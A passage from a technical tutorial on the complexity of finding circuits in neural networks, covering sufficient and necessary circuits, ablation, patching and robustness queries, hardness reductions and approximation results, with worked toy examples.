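$$a=b=\mathrm{relu}(x_1),\qquad c=d=\mathrm{relu}(x_2),\qquad \text{output 1 if } 2a+b+c-d-2\ge 0.$$

The contributions of $c$ and $d$ cancel, so the network outputs 1 exactly when $x_1=1$. Removing a neuron means setting its value to 0. On the input $(1,1)$, every hidden neuron has value 1. Neuron $a$ alone gives $2-2=0$, which is just enough to output 1, and the pair $b$ and $c$ also gives $1+1-2=0$. Every circuit below includes the input and output neurons, so the sets and sizes refer to hidden neurons only.

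### The query template

Adolfi and colleagues generate their queries from a template. One of its simplest forms is:

- **Input:** an MLP $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$.
- **Output:** a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons with $C(x)=M(x)$, if one exists.

Changing one part of this at a time gives the other variants.

A local query covers one input or a finite set of inputs, while a global query covers every possible input. For example, the circuit $\{b,c\}$ matches the network on $(1,1)$ but not on $(1,0)$, where $c$ is 0 and the total is too low. The circuit $\{a\}$ matches the network on all four inputs. The global version adds a "for all" after the "there exists", which moves this query from NP to $\Sigma_2^p$.

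*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a coverage between the two, requiring the circuit to stay close to the network's output on every input near the given ones. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by testing sampled inputs met this condition. Circuits found with software that proves properties of networks always met it, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

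The circuit's size can be bounded by $u$, unbounded, or as small as possible. With no bound and no other condition, finding a sufficient circuit is trivial because the whole network is one.

The answer to a query can be a yes or no, a circuit, or a count of circuits. Hardness proofs usually concern the yes-or-no version, but they also apply to the search for a circuit, since finding one settles whether one exists. A count measures redundancy. On $(1,1)$, for example, eight of the sixteen sets of hidden neurons reproduce the output. Redundancy can make a circuit easier to find but, as Adolfi and colleagues point out, it also leaves competing explanations. The circuit $\{a\}$ explains the output by $x_1$ alone, while $\{b,c\}$ explains it by $x_1$ and $x_2$ together.

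### The circuit queries

A **sufficient circuit** reproduces the network's output when run on its own. We can study it in place of the whole network, and a smallest one is the shortest description of the behaviour in terms of neurons.

**Circuit ablation** means finding at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output. The answer shows which neurons the network depends on in its current state, and how to switch a behaviour off. On the input $(1,1)$, removing $a$ is enough, because the total falls to $-1$. In the global version, removing the neurons has to change the output on every possible input.

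**Circuit clamping** is similar, but fixes the chosen neurons at a given value $r$ instead of 0. On $(0,0)$ the network outputs 0, and clamping $a$ to 1 changes the output to 1. Ablation can't do this, because all the hidden neurons are already at 0.

Ablation is often criticized because 0 is an arbitrary value that a neuron may never take in normal use. **Circuit patching** instead takes the values from another run of the same network. Given an input $y$ and a set $X$ of other inputs, the task is to find at most $k$ neurons such that copying their values from the run on $y$ into the run on any $x$ in $X$ makes the network give its answer for $y$. These neurons control the behaviour in context, so they are candidates for steering or editing the model. With $y=(1,1)$ and $X=\{(0,0),(0,1)\}$, copying $a$ is enough.

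A **necessary circuit** is a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit in the network. Ablating a set of neurons can change the output even when a sufficient circuit remains. On $(1,1)$, removing $a$ changes the output, but also removing $d$ changes it back, because the sufficient circuit $\{b,c\}$ is still there. The set $\{a,b\}$ is a necessary circuit for this input, but no single hidden neuron is, because none belongs to every sufficient circuit. For the global query, $a$ alone is a necessary circuit.

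**Circuit robustness** is the yes-or-no query of whether the output stays the same whenever at most $k$ neurons in a chosen region $H$ of the network are missing. A yes means the behaviour has backups. On $(1,1)$, the region $\{b,c,d\}$ can lose any one neuron, but not both $b$ and $c$. When $H$ is the whole network, this is the ablation query with yes and no swapped.

**Gnostic neurons** respond to a particular concept, so they are candidate places to edit that concept. Given two sets of inputs $X$ and $Y$ and a threshold $t$, the task is to find at least $k$ neurons whose value is at least $t$ on every input in $X$ and below $t$ on every input in $Y$. With $t=1$, both $a$ and $b$ separate the inputs with $x_1=1$ from those with $x_1=0$. But the definition doesn't involve the network's output, and removing $b$ never changes that output. Adolfi and colleagues note that the query would still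 be solvable in polynomial time if it also tested the neurons' effect on the output.

### Minimal and minimum

Like a sufficient reason, a circuit can be subset-minimal or cardinally minimal, which Adolfi and colleagues call minimal and minimum. A circuit is minimal if removing any set of its neurons, not just any single neuron, breaks it. On $(1,1)$, $\{b,c\}$ is minimal because neither neuron is enough alone, but it is not minimum because $\{a\}$ is smaller.

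Two weaker conditions are also in use. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The whole example network is quasi-minimal on $(1,1)$ because removing $a$ breaks it, even though $a$ is sufficient without the other three neurons. Hadad and colleagues add local minimality, which requires that removing any single neuron breaks the circuit. A locally minimal circuit may still not be minimal. In one of their examples, the output is the exclusive-or of three components, one that carries $x_2$ and two that carry $x_1$. Removing either copy of $x_1$ changes the output, but removing both leaves $x_2$, the correct output.

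The choice between minimal and minimum can change the complexity class. If we delete $d$ from the example network, the remaining weights are all positive, so adding neurons to a sufficient circuit for $(1,1)$ always keeps it sufficient. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity and prove that, when it holds, one greedy pass produces a minimal circuit. The pass tries to drop each neuron in turn, as the procedure for decision trees does with features. For one input, each check is a single run, so the pass takes polynomial time. The result again depends on the order in which neurons are tried. Trying to drop $a$ first leaves $\{b,c\}$, and trying to drop $b$ first leaves $\{a\}$.

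Finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard even under monotonicity, because the network in Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proof has no negative weights. Hadad and colleagues show that, in this case, a minimum circuit is a smallest set that overlaps with every necessary circuit (a "blocking set" in their terms). Finding such a set is an instance of Hitting Set, a standard NP-complete problem with good practical solvers.

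Without monotonicity, the greedy pass can fail to produce even a minimal circuit. If $d$ is back in the network and the pass tries the neurons in alphabetical order, it keeps $a$, drops $b$, keeps $c$ to offset $d$, and then drops $d$. The result, $\{a,c\}$, is not minimal because $c$ was needed only to offset $d$. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size in a general MLP as an open problem.

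### Candidate parameters

For the example network and one of its circuits, the seven properties that Adolfi and colleagues use as parameters are:

| Parameter | Whole network | Circuit with $a$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, counting input and output layers | 3 | 3 |
| Width of the largest layer | 4 | 2 |
| Total number of neurons | 7 | 4 |
| Number of inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Number of outputs | 1 | 1 |
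| Largest weight | 2 | 2 |
| Largest bias, ignoring its sign | 2 | 2 |

Some of the fourteen parameters depend on others. A sufficient circuit keeps all the inputs and outputs and has to pass through every layer, so it matches the network in three of the seven rows. The total number of neurons is at most the depth times the width, so a network with small depth and width is small overall. An FPT result for the two together is therefore of little use for large models.

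Some parameters belong to particular queries, such as the size of the region $H$ in the robustness query. Others describe the input data. For patching and gnostic neurons, these include the number of inputs in $X$ and $Y$, which Adolfi and colleagues do not use as parameters. For queries about features, they include the number of values each feature can take.

Wareham (2022) explains in *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)* that the choice of parameters depends on the purpose. To find the sources of a problem's difficulty, researchers should include parameters for every aspect of the input and output, even those that are large in practice. To find usable algorithms, they should include only quantities known to be small in at least some real cases. In both cases the results go into an intractability map, which records for every set of parameters whether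 the problem is FPT, not FPT or still unresolved. The first algorithms for such a map need not be fast, because researchers often find much better ones once they know that a problem is FPT.

### Sources of intractability in models of cognition

Cognitive scientists used this method before anyone applied it to circuits in trained networks. Many of their models describe mental abilities as solving NP-hard problems, yet people seem to perform these tasks quickly. *Tractable Cognition* (Van Rooij, 2003) studied the thesis that minds can compute only tractable functions. One version of the thesis counts a function as tractable only if it can be computed in polynomial time. Van Rooij proposed a looser version that also includes problems that are FPT for parameters that are small in practice.

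Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, define a source of complexity as a set of parameters for which a problem is FPT, but not for any proper subset of them. A problem can have several sources. They apply the definition to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, in which people match the relations in one structure, such as planets revolving around the sun, to those in another, such as electrons revolving around a nucleus. Even two structures with six nodes each allow 13,327 mappings.

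A program based on the theory ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer and a general than on one between the solar system and the atom. Its developers suspected that flat structures, with little nesting of relations, were the cause, and also pointed to repeated labels. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues proved that the number of objects is a source of complexity and that flatness and repeated labels are not. The composer analogy has six objects on each side, while the solar system analogy has two. Timing the program could not have settled this, because a different algorithm might be fast on the same inputs.

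In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) showed that limiting the depth of nested beliefs, as in "you believe that I believe", does not alone make reasoning about other people's beliefs tractable in their formal model. This result was similarly unexpected, because many researchers had assumed that nesting is what makes such reasoning hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham then applied the method to neural networks, first in the 2024 conference paper *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* and then in the larger study that contains the template.

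### Small parameters, simpler models and weaker answers

There are three easily confused ways to make a hard query easier. Van de Pol and colleagues illustrate two of them with the travelling salesperson problem, where the task is to find a short round trip through a set of cities. The first is to restrict the inputs. If all the cities lie on a circle, the problem is almost trivial, but this doesn't tell us what happens when one city lies elsewhere. The second is to choose a parameter, such as the number of cities inside a line drawn around the outermost ones. The problem is FPT with this parameter, and the running time rises gradually as more cities lie inside. The third is to accept a longer trip than necessary, which changes the answer but not the inputs.

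The same options exist for explanation queries:

- **Keeping a parameter small.** To check local robustness for a region of 20 neurons, an algorithm can try all the subsets of the region, which takes about a million runs of the network. The number of runs is the same however large the rest of the network is.
- **Restricting the model class.** An MLP with no hidden layer is a perceptron, for which a smallest sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time. Another option is to allow only monotone functions, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The lender's rule is monotone, so to check a sufficient reason for an approval, it is enough to set all the other features to 0 and run the model once.
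- **Asking for less.** A quasi-minimal circuit can be found in polynomial time for any MLP and any single input, but it may contain many neurons that the behaviour does not need.

An explanation query that is easy for the shallowest models can still be hard for slightly deeper ones, so depth may not be a useful parameter. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for perceptrons, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for networks with just one hidden layer.

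Size limits can also cause confusion. Searching for a sufficient circuit of at most five neurons keeps a parameter small, and a negative answer usefully rules out every circuit of that size. Without the limit, the query is less demanding because the whole network is a valid answer.

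## Proving that a restriction does not help: finding small circuits

A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $2^n$ possible circuits, but that number alone does not make small circuits hard to find. A graph can also have exponentially many spanning trees (sets of edges that join all the vertices without forming a loop), yet a simple greedy algorithm finds one with the lowest total edge weight. To prove hardness, we need a reduction from a problem already known to be hard, and Adolfi and colleagues use Clique. Their reduction keeps most properties of the network constant or dependent only on the clique size $k$, so it rules out thousands of parameter combinations at once.

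### From a graph to a network

The query is whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons reproduces the network's output on one input. For sufficient circuits, sizes in this section include the input and output neurons. Given a graph and a number $k\ge 3$, the reduction builds a network with four layers:

1. The input layer is a single neuron, which receives the value 1.
2. The next layer has one neuron per vertex. Each takes the input with weight 1 and has bias 0.
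3. The third layer has one neuron per edge. It adds the values of its two endpoints and has bias $-1$, so it is active only if both endpoints are.
4. The output neuron adds the values of all the edge neurons and has bias $-(k(k-1)/2-1)$. The network outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

A clique of $k$ vertices has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, so the output is 1 exactly when at least that many edge neurons are active. The size limit is $u=k(k-1)/2+k+2$, which is just enough for the edge and vertex neurons of one clique, plus the input and output neurons.

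Take the graph with vertices $a$ to $e$ and edges $ab$, $bc$, $ac$, $cd$ and $de$, which is a triangle with a tail, and let $k=3$. The network is

$$v_a=\dots=v_e=\mathrm{relu}(x),\qquad e_{ab}=\mathrm{relu}(v_a+v_b-1)\ \text{and so on},$$
$$\text{output 1 if } e_{ab}+e_{bc}+e_{ac}+e_{cd}+e_{de}-2>0.$$

It has 12 neurons, and the size limit is $3+3+2=8$. On the input $x=1$, the full network and two of its circuits behave as follows:

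| | Full network | Triangle $a,b,c$ | Path $c,d,e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex neurons, all with value 1 | $a,b,c,d,e$ | $a,b,c$ | $c,d,e$ |
| Edge neurons with value 1 | $ab,bc,ac,cd,de$ | $ab,bc,ac$ | $cd,de$ |
| Edge neurons with value 0 | none | none | $ab$ |
| Total at the output neuron | $5-2=3$ | $3-2=1$ | $2-2=0$ |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of neurons | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The triangle's circuit reproduces the output within the size limit. The limit allows the other circuit a third edge neuron, but no third edge joins $c$, $d$ and $e$. Adding the neuron for $ab$ does not help, because its endpoints are missing, so its total is $0+0-1$ and its value is 0.

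The last circuit fails only because it outputs 0 when the total is exactly 0. The MLPs in earlier sections output 1 in that case. Under that convention this circuit would pass, so the proof would need an output bias of $-3$ instead of $-2$.

A circuit of eight neurons can pass only if the graph contains a triangle. The circuit has six neurons besides the input and output, and at least three of these must be active edge neurons. That leaves at most three vertex neurons, and three vertices have three edges among them only if every pair is joined. Similarly, for any $k$, at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons must be active, which leaves at most $k$ vertex neurons, and $k$ vertices have that many edges among them only if they form a clique. So the network has a sufficient circuit within the size limit exactly when the graph has a clique of size $k$. The translation takes polynomial time and Clique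 is NP-hard, so the circuit query is NP-hard too.

### Which parameters the proof rules out

For a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, the fourteen parameters have these values:

| Parameter | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 4 |
| Number of inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Number of outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring its sign | $k(k-1)/2-1$ | $k(k-1)/2-1$ |
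| Width of the largest layer | the larger of $n$ and $m$ | $k(k-1)/2$ |
| Total number of neurons | $n+m+2$ | $k(k-1)/2+k+2$ |

The first four rows are constant, so finding a smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard even for networks with four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. Limiting these quantities therefore cannot give even an XP algorithm unless P = NP.

Four more entries, the two biases and the circuit's width and size, depend on $k$ but not on the size of the graph, as an fpt-reduction requires. Clique is W[1]-hard parameterized by $k$, so the circuit query is W[1]-hard parameterized by all twelve parameters together. By the rule for hardness, the query is not FPT for any of the 4,095 non-empty sets of these parameters unless FPT = W[1]. Finding a small circuit is therefore hard even in a shallow network with small weights. The query is still in XP, because an algorithm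 can try every circuit of at most $u$ neurons.

The hardness proof does not apply when the parameter is the network's width or total number of neurons, because both must grow with the graph for the network to represent it. Trying every circuit is an FPT algorithm when the parameter is the total number of neurons, or depth and width together. Neither that algorithm nor the hardness proof covers width alone, where a narrow network may have any number of layers.

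The input plays almost no part in the proof. Adolfi and colleagues note that we can give the input connection a weight of 0 and let the input neuron's bias supply the 1, so that the network ignores its input. The difficulty comes from choosing among the neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results also bear on searches for individual neurons in language models, because transformers contain MLPs.

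The reduction also shows that counting sufficient circuits of a bounded size is #P-hard. For the same twelve parameters, it is #W[1]-hard, where #W[1] is the counting counterpart of W[1]. Each clique of size $k$ corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit of size $u$, and no sufficient circuit is smaller, so the number of sufficient circuits of size at most $u$ equals the number of cliques of size $k$. In the example, both numbers are 1.

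Counting can be hard even when finding one example is easy. Adolfi and colleagues show that counting minimal circuits of any size is #P-hard. Their proof uses a network whose minimal circuits correspond to a graph's minimal vertex covers. A greedy algorithm finds one minimal vertex cover quickly, but counting them all is #P-complete.

### One input or every input

On input 0, every vertex and edge neuron in the Clique network is 0, and the full network and every circuit output 0. A circuit that matches the network on input 1 therefore matches it on both possible inputs. The same construction proves that the global query is NP-hard and W[1]-hard for the same twelve parameters.

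With one input neuron, checking all inputs takes only two runs. The check becomes slow when there are many input neurons, which makes the global query $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, while the local query is NP-complete. The proof for the global query starts from a problem about a logical formula that is true under every assignment. The formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of variables or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether some $k$ of the terms are enough to keep it always true. For example, $y$ is unnecessary in $x\vee\bar x\vee y$, although the terms in the proof have three variables each.

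The network contains:

- an input neuron for each variable;
- two neurons for each variable, one with its value and one with the negated value;
- a neuron for each term, which is active if the term is true;
- a guard neuron, which adds up all the neurons for variables and negated variables and is active only if the total reaches the number of variables;
- a second neuron for each term, which is active if both the term's first neuron and the guard are active;
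- an output neuron, which gives 1 if any of these second neurons is active.

For every assignment, exactly one neuron of each variable's pair is active, so the guard is always active in the full network. If a circuit leaves out any neuron from these pairs, some assignment switches the guard off and changes the output to 0. A circuit that works for all inputs can therefore leave out only whole terms, and the remaining terms must be true under every assignment. The network for the short formula above has 14 neurons, and the smallest circuit that works for all inputs has 12, because it leaves out the two neurons for $y$.

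The local query is in NP, so a program can efficiently translate it into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a small enough circuit exists. Solvers for such formulas often work well in practice, even on large instances. An efficient translation of the global query into such a formula would imply that NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a model agrees with it on a test set but not elsewhere. The explanation is only partial because the gap concerns how hard it is to find a circuit that works everywhere. A circuit tested on a few inputs can fail on others, however easy it was to find.

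Besides the digit classifier, Hadad and colleagues tested networks for three other image tasks. Only 10% to 47% of the circuits they found by sampling stayed close to the network's output throughout a small region around the inputs used to find them. The certified circuits were on average only 2% to 26% larger, but each took about fifty minutes to find, compared with three minutes by sampling.

Researchers who study large language models usually work with a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model, and the resulting explanations can be just as local. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features of such networks before and after small changes to a sentence. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 of the 20 features in place for one kind of imitation network, and rephrasing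 the sentence left about 2. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements.

### The other circuit queries

Adolfi and colleagues use similar constructions for the other queries. The last column of the table below lists parameters that are not enough to make each query tractable, even when all of them are small, for both the local and global versions.

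| Query | One input | All inputs | Parameterized result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | W[1]-hard for the twelve parameters above |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard for the same twelve |
| Counting sufficient circuits of bounded size | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard for the same twelve |
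| Circuit ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | W[1]-hard for depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases and number of neurons removed |
| Circuit clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | W[1]-hard for depth, outputs, weights, biases and number of neurons clamped |
| Circuit patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | W[2]-hard for depth, outputs, weights, biases and number of neurons patched |
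| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | W[1]-hard for depth, inputs, outputs, weights and circuit size |
| Circuit robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coW[1]-hard for depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases and number of missing neurons |

**Ablation** needs a different network from the one used for Clique, because removing a vertex neuron from that network can only switch edges off. The new network gives each vertex three neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$, where $p$ and $q$ always have the value 1 and $r=\mathrm{relu}(q-2p)$. Removing $p$ raises $r$ from 0 to 1, which switches the vertex on. All the vertices start switched off, so the network outputs 0, and removing $k$ neurons can change this output exactly when the graph has a clique of size $k$. The hardness of the robustness query follows from the same network, with the yes and no answers swapped.

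**Patching** is W[2]-hard by a reduction from Dominating Set. The reduction takes the network used for the smallest-change query and adds one layer that copies the inputs. The network outputs 0 on the all-zeros input and 1 on the all-ones input. Patching copies values from the all-ones run into the all-zeros run, and the output becomes 1 exactly when the patched vertices form a dominating set. Patching a later neuron $h_v$ is never better, because patching the copy of $v$ also switches on $h_v$ and may switch on the neurons of $v$'s neighbours. Switching on more inputs never undoes the change, so the proof also covers the global query. Adolfi and colleagues use a similar network of AND gates, but its biases grow with the graph. The biases here stay at 0 or 1, so the largest bias can be one of the parameters.

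**Necessary circuits** correspond to Hitting Set. Each sufficient circuit in the constructed network includes the neurons for all the elements of at least one set, so a collection of element neurons overlaps every sufficient circuit exactly when the corresponding elements hit every set.

Global ablation, clamping and patching are NP-hard and in $\Sigma_2^p$, as are both versions of the necessary-circuit query, but their exact complexity is open. The hardness proofs for global ablation and clamping use networks that ignore their inputs, so the proofs do not capture any difficulty that comes from having many inputs. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the gap between local and global queries extends beyond sufficient circuits.

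This gap does not appear for robustness. The global robustness query has been placed in $\Pi_2^p$, the counterpart of $\Sigma_2^p$ with yes and no swapped, but it is also in coNP. The query asks whether the output stays the same for all inputs and for all small sets of missing neurons. Because both conditions are "for all" statements, one input and one small set of neurons whose removal changes the output are enough to prove that the answer is no. The gap can appear only when a query combines "there exists" with "for all".

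The complexity of finding a quasi-minimal circuit or gnostic neurons is also open for the global versions, although the local versions take polynomial time.

### Approximately smallest circuits

A circuit slightly larger than the smallest one would often be good enough. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation:

1. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a circuit with at most $c$ neurons more than the smallest, where $c$ is the same for all networks.
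2. For every percentage, however small, there is a polynomial-time algorithm whose circuit exceeds the smallest by at most that percentage. This is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). The exponent in the running time may rise as the percentage falls.
3. The algorithm always runs in polynomial time and is wrong on only a small number of the instances of each size.
4. The algorithm makes random choices, always runs in polynomial time and is right with high probability on every instance.
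5. The algorithm makes random choices, is always right and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues use Vertex Cover to rule out a PTAS for sufficient circuits. Clique does not work here because it is a maximization problem, so a nearly smallest circuit does not translate into a nearly largest clique. The new network has five layers: the input, a NOT gate for each vertex, an AND gate for each edge that combines the NOT gates of its two endpoints, a NOT gate for each edge, and an AND gate as the output. On the input 1, the vertex gates are 0, the edge AND gates are 0, the edge NOT gates are 1, and the output is 1.

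A sufficient circuit must keep the second neuron of every edge. That neuron connects to the input only through the edge's first neuron and at least one endpoint, so the circuit must keep an endpoint of every edge, and the vertices it keeps form a vertex cover. This step relies on the requirement that a circuit's neurons be connected from end to end. Without it, a circuit could drop most of the vertex neurons, since their value on this input is 0. For the triangle with a tail, the network has 17 neurons. The smallest vertex covers have three vertices, such as $\{a,c,d\}$, so the smallest circuit has $2\cdot5+3+2=15$ neurons.

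Most of these neurons are the same in every circuit, so a small percentage error in the circuit's size can mean a larger percentage error in the cover's size. The error in the cover is bounded if every vertex has at most $B$ edges. A cover then needs at least $m/B$ vertices, and the smallest circuit has at most $6B$ times as many neurons as the smallest cover has vertices. For $B=3$, a circuit at most 1% too large gives a cover at most 18% too large. A PTAS for circuits would therefore give a PTAS for Vertex Cover on such graphs, which is impossible unless P = NP.

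This also rules out an algorithm with a fixed additive error. Suppose an algorithm always came within five neurons of the smallest circuit. To get within 1%, we could first try all circuits of up to 500 neurons, which takes a very long but still polynomial time. If none worked, the smallest circuit would have more than 500 neurons, so five extra would add less than 1%. The same argument applies to every percentage, so the algorithm would give a PTAS.

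The global version needs a modified graph. For a graph with the single edge $ab$, the circuit that keeps only the vertex $a$ is correct on the input 1. On the input 0, however, it outputs 1 while the full network outputs 0. To output 0, a circuit must contain both endpoints of at least one edge. Adolfi and colleagues therefore add an edge whose endpoints each have so many other edges that every small vertex cover includes both.

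The Vertex Cover reduction does not rule out an efficient algorithm that finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. If every vertex has an edge, even the full network built by the reduction is within that limit, because only the vertex neurons can be removed and there are at most $2m$ of them. The results for other queries are stronger. The reductions from Dominating Set to ablation, clamping and patching preserve the size of the solution, so an efficient algorithm that stayed within any constant factor of the smallest set of neurons would do the same for Dominating Set, which would imply FPT = W[1]. For necessary circuits, achieving a constant factor efficiently would imply P = NP. These results do not rule out a factor that grows slowly with the size of the network, such as the logarithmic factor that a greedy algorithm achieves for Dominating Set.

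Computing robustness means finding the largest number of missing neurons a network can tolerate, rather than a smallest set. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute this number to within a fixed error. They leave the other kinds of approximation open for this query.

They only sketch the proof against the last three kinds, which relies on general results about NP-hard problems and on further conjectures about complexity classes. The result for the third kind does not rule out an algorithm that works on 99% of the instances of a given size, because the remaining 1% is still an exponentially large number.

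Researchers can still find small circuits in particular networks, but they usually cannot tell how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies sufficient circuits in simulated networks based on maps of neural wiring, describes its circuit sizes as the best found, not as proven minima. It also rejects overlap with a single reference circuit as a measure of success, because sufficient circuits are generally not unique.

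A lower bound for the specific network can reduce this uncertainty. Under monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues list blocking sets of up to three neurons and compute the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. Every sufficient circuit must also overlap with all of them, so none can be smaller than this set. In some of their runs, the greedy pass found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller sufficient circuit exists.

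## Making circuit queries tractable

Finding a small sufficient circuit is FPT when the parameter is the total number of neurons, but the algorithm is practical only for the smallest networks. Two other results are more practical. Checking robustness is FPT in the size of the region under test, and a quasi-minimal circuit can be found in polynomial time for any network.

### Trying every circuit

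The FPT algorithm for sufficient circuits runs every possible circuit on the given input and checks whether one within the size limit reproduces the network's output. The input and output neurons always stay, so a network with $n$ removable neurons has $2^n$ circuits. At a million runs per second, the search takes:

| Removable neurons | Circuits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
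| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ years |

This satisfies the definition of FPT with $f(n)=2^n$, but the parameter is nearly the size of the whole input, so the result shows little more than that tiny networks are easy to search. The result for depth and width together comes from the same algorithm and is no more useful, since four hidden layers of 25 neurons give 100 removable neurons.

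The other queries require more computation. For the global version, the algorithm has to run each circuit on every possible input. To find a necessary circuit, it has to compare each candidate set with each sufficient circuit, which can mean $4^n$ pairs for $n$ neurons, or about $10^{18}$ for 30 neurons.

An XP algorithm can be much faster than this FPT algorithm. With 100 removable neurons, only about 79 million circuits keep five or fewer, and trying all of these circuits takes about 79 seconds at the same speed of a million circuits per second.

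### Robustness of a small region

Robustness is more promising because the user chooses the region $H$. For example, a user could choose 20 neurons that a discovery method left out of a circuit, to check whether the output depends on any of them. The algorithm removes each set of at most $k$ neurons in $H$ in turn, runs the rest of the network on the input, and returns "no" if any removal changes the output.

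A region of 20 neurons has $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, but the algorithm has to test only 1,350 of them if at most three neurons may be missing. Adolfi and colleagues use a looser bound in their proof, $|H|\cdot|H|^{|H|}$, which is about $2\times10^{27}$ for the same region. Either bound proves the problem is FPT, but only the tighter one shows that the algorithm is usable.

For the global query, the proof by Adolfi and colleagues has the number of inputs as a parameter alongside the size of the region, because the algorithm repeats every test on all possible combinations of input values. With a region of 20 neurons and 20 yes-or-no inputs, the algorithm needs about $10^{12}$ runs, or 13 days at a million per second. They state in the main text that limiting region size alone is again enough to make the query tractable, but their summary table lists that case as open.

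Limiting region size alone does not make the global query tractable unless P = NP. Consider a network that evaluates a logical formula, with a neuron $g$ in its last hidden layer that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. We add a neuron $h$ to the same layer that always has the value 1, and let the network output 1 if $g+h-2\ge0$ and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 exactly when the formula is true, but without $h$ it is always 0. The region $\{h\}$ is therefore robust for all inputs exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, and checking this is coNP-complete. So the global query is coNP-hard even for a region of one neuron.

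### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit

The neuron known to break a quasi-minimal circuit when removed is its breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues find both the circuit and the breaking point by binary search:

1. Put the hidden neurons in some order, and consider the circuits that remain after removing the first 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to all of them.
2. Mark the full network as working and the empty circuit as failing.
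3. Run the circuit halfway between the two marks. If it reproduces the network's output, move the "working" mark there. Otherwise, move the "failing" mark there.
4. Repeat until the marks are next to each other. The circuit at the "working" mark is quasi-minimal, and the breaking point is the neuron that separates it from the failing circuit.

Every run halves the distance between the marks, so a network with a million hidden neurons takes about 20 runs.

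The small network from earlier shows what can go wrong. It has $a=b=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and $c=d=\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, and it outputs 1 if $2a+b+c-d-2\ge0$. On the input $(1,1)$, removing the neurons in the order $b,c,d,a$ gives:

| Removed | Remaining | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $a,b,c,d$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | $a,c,d$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b,c$ | $a,d$ | $-1$ | 0 |
| $b,c,d$ | $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| all | none | $-2$ | 0 |

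The search first tests the middle row, which fails, and then the row above it, which works. It returns $\{a,c,d\}$ with $c$ as the breaking point. It never tests the fourth row, where $a$ alone is sufficient. The order $d,c,b,a$ gives $\{a\}$, the smallest circuit, while any order that starts with $a,b$ or $a,c$ gives the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose an order that favours small circuits, but this does not guarantee one.

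Unlike a minimal circuit, a quasi-minimal one may contain any number of unnecessary neurons, so it may not be a short description of the behaviour. Its breaking point may also be unimportant to the full network. Removing $c$ breaks $\{a,c,d\}$ only because $c$ offsets $d$, and removing $c$ from the full network leaves the output at 1.

The search also works only if the empty circuit fails. On the input $(0,0)$, the example network outputs 0 and so does every circuit, so no hidden neuron can be a breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues avoid this by removing the output neuron too, but then that neuron can be the breaking point, which explains nothing. Hadad and colleagues instead explicitly require the empty circuit to fail.

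**Quasi-minimal patching** works the same way in reverse. The set of copied neurons may be any size, but it must include a known breaking point. If we leave out that neuron and copy the rest of the set from the run on $y$, the network fails to give its answer for $y$ on at least one input in $X$. The search starts with the range between copying no values, which fails, and copying all of them, which works. Each step runs the network once per input in $X$.

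In the earlier example, with $y=(1,1)$ and $X=\{(0,0),(0,1)\}$, copying $a$ is enough to steer the network. The search finds this with the order $a,b,c,d$. With the order $d,c,b,a$, it returns all four neurons, with $a$ as the breaking point. This result still identifies a neuron worth studying, but it includes three neurons that we don't need to change.

### What greedy pruning finds

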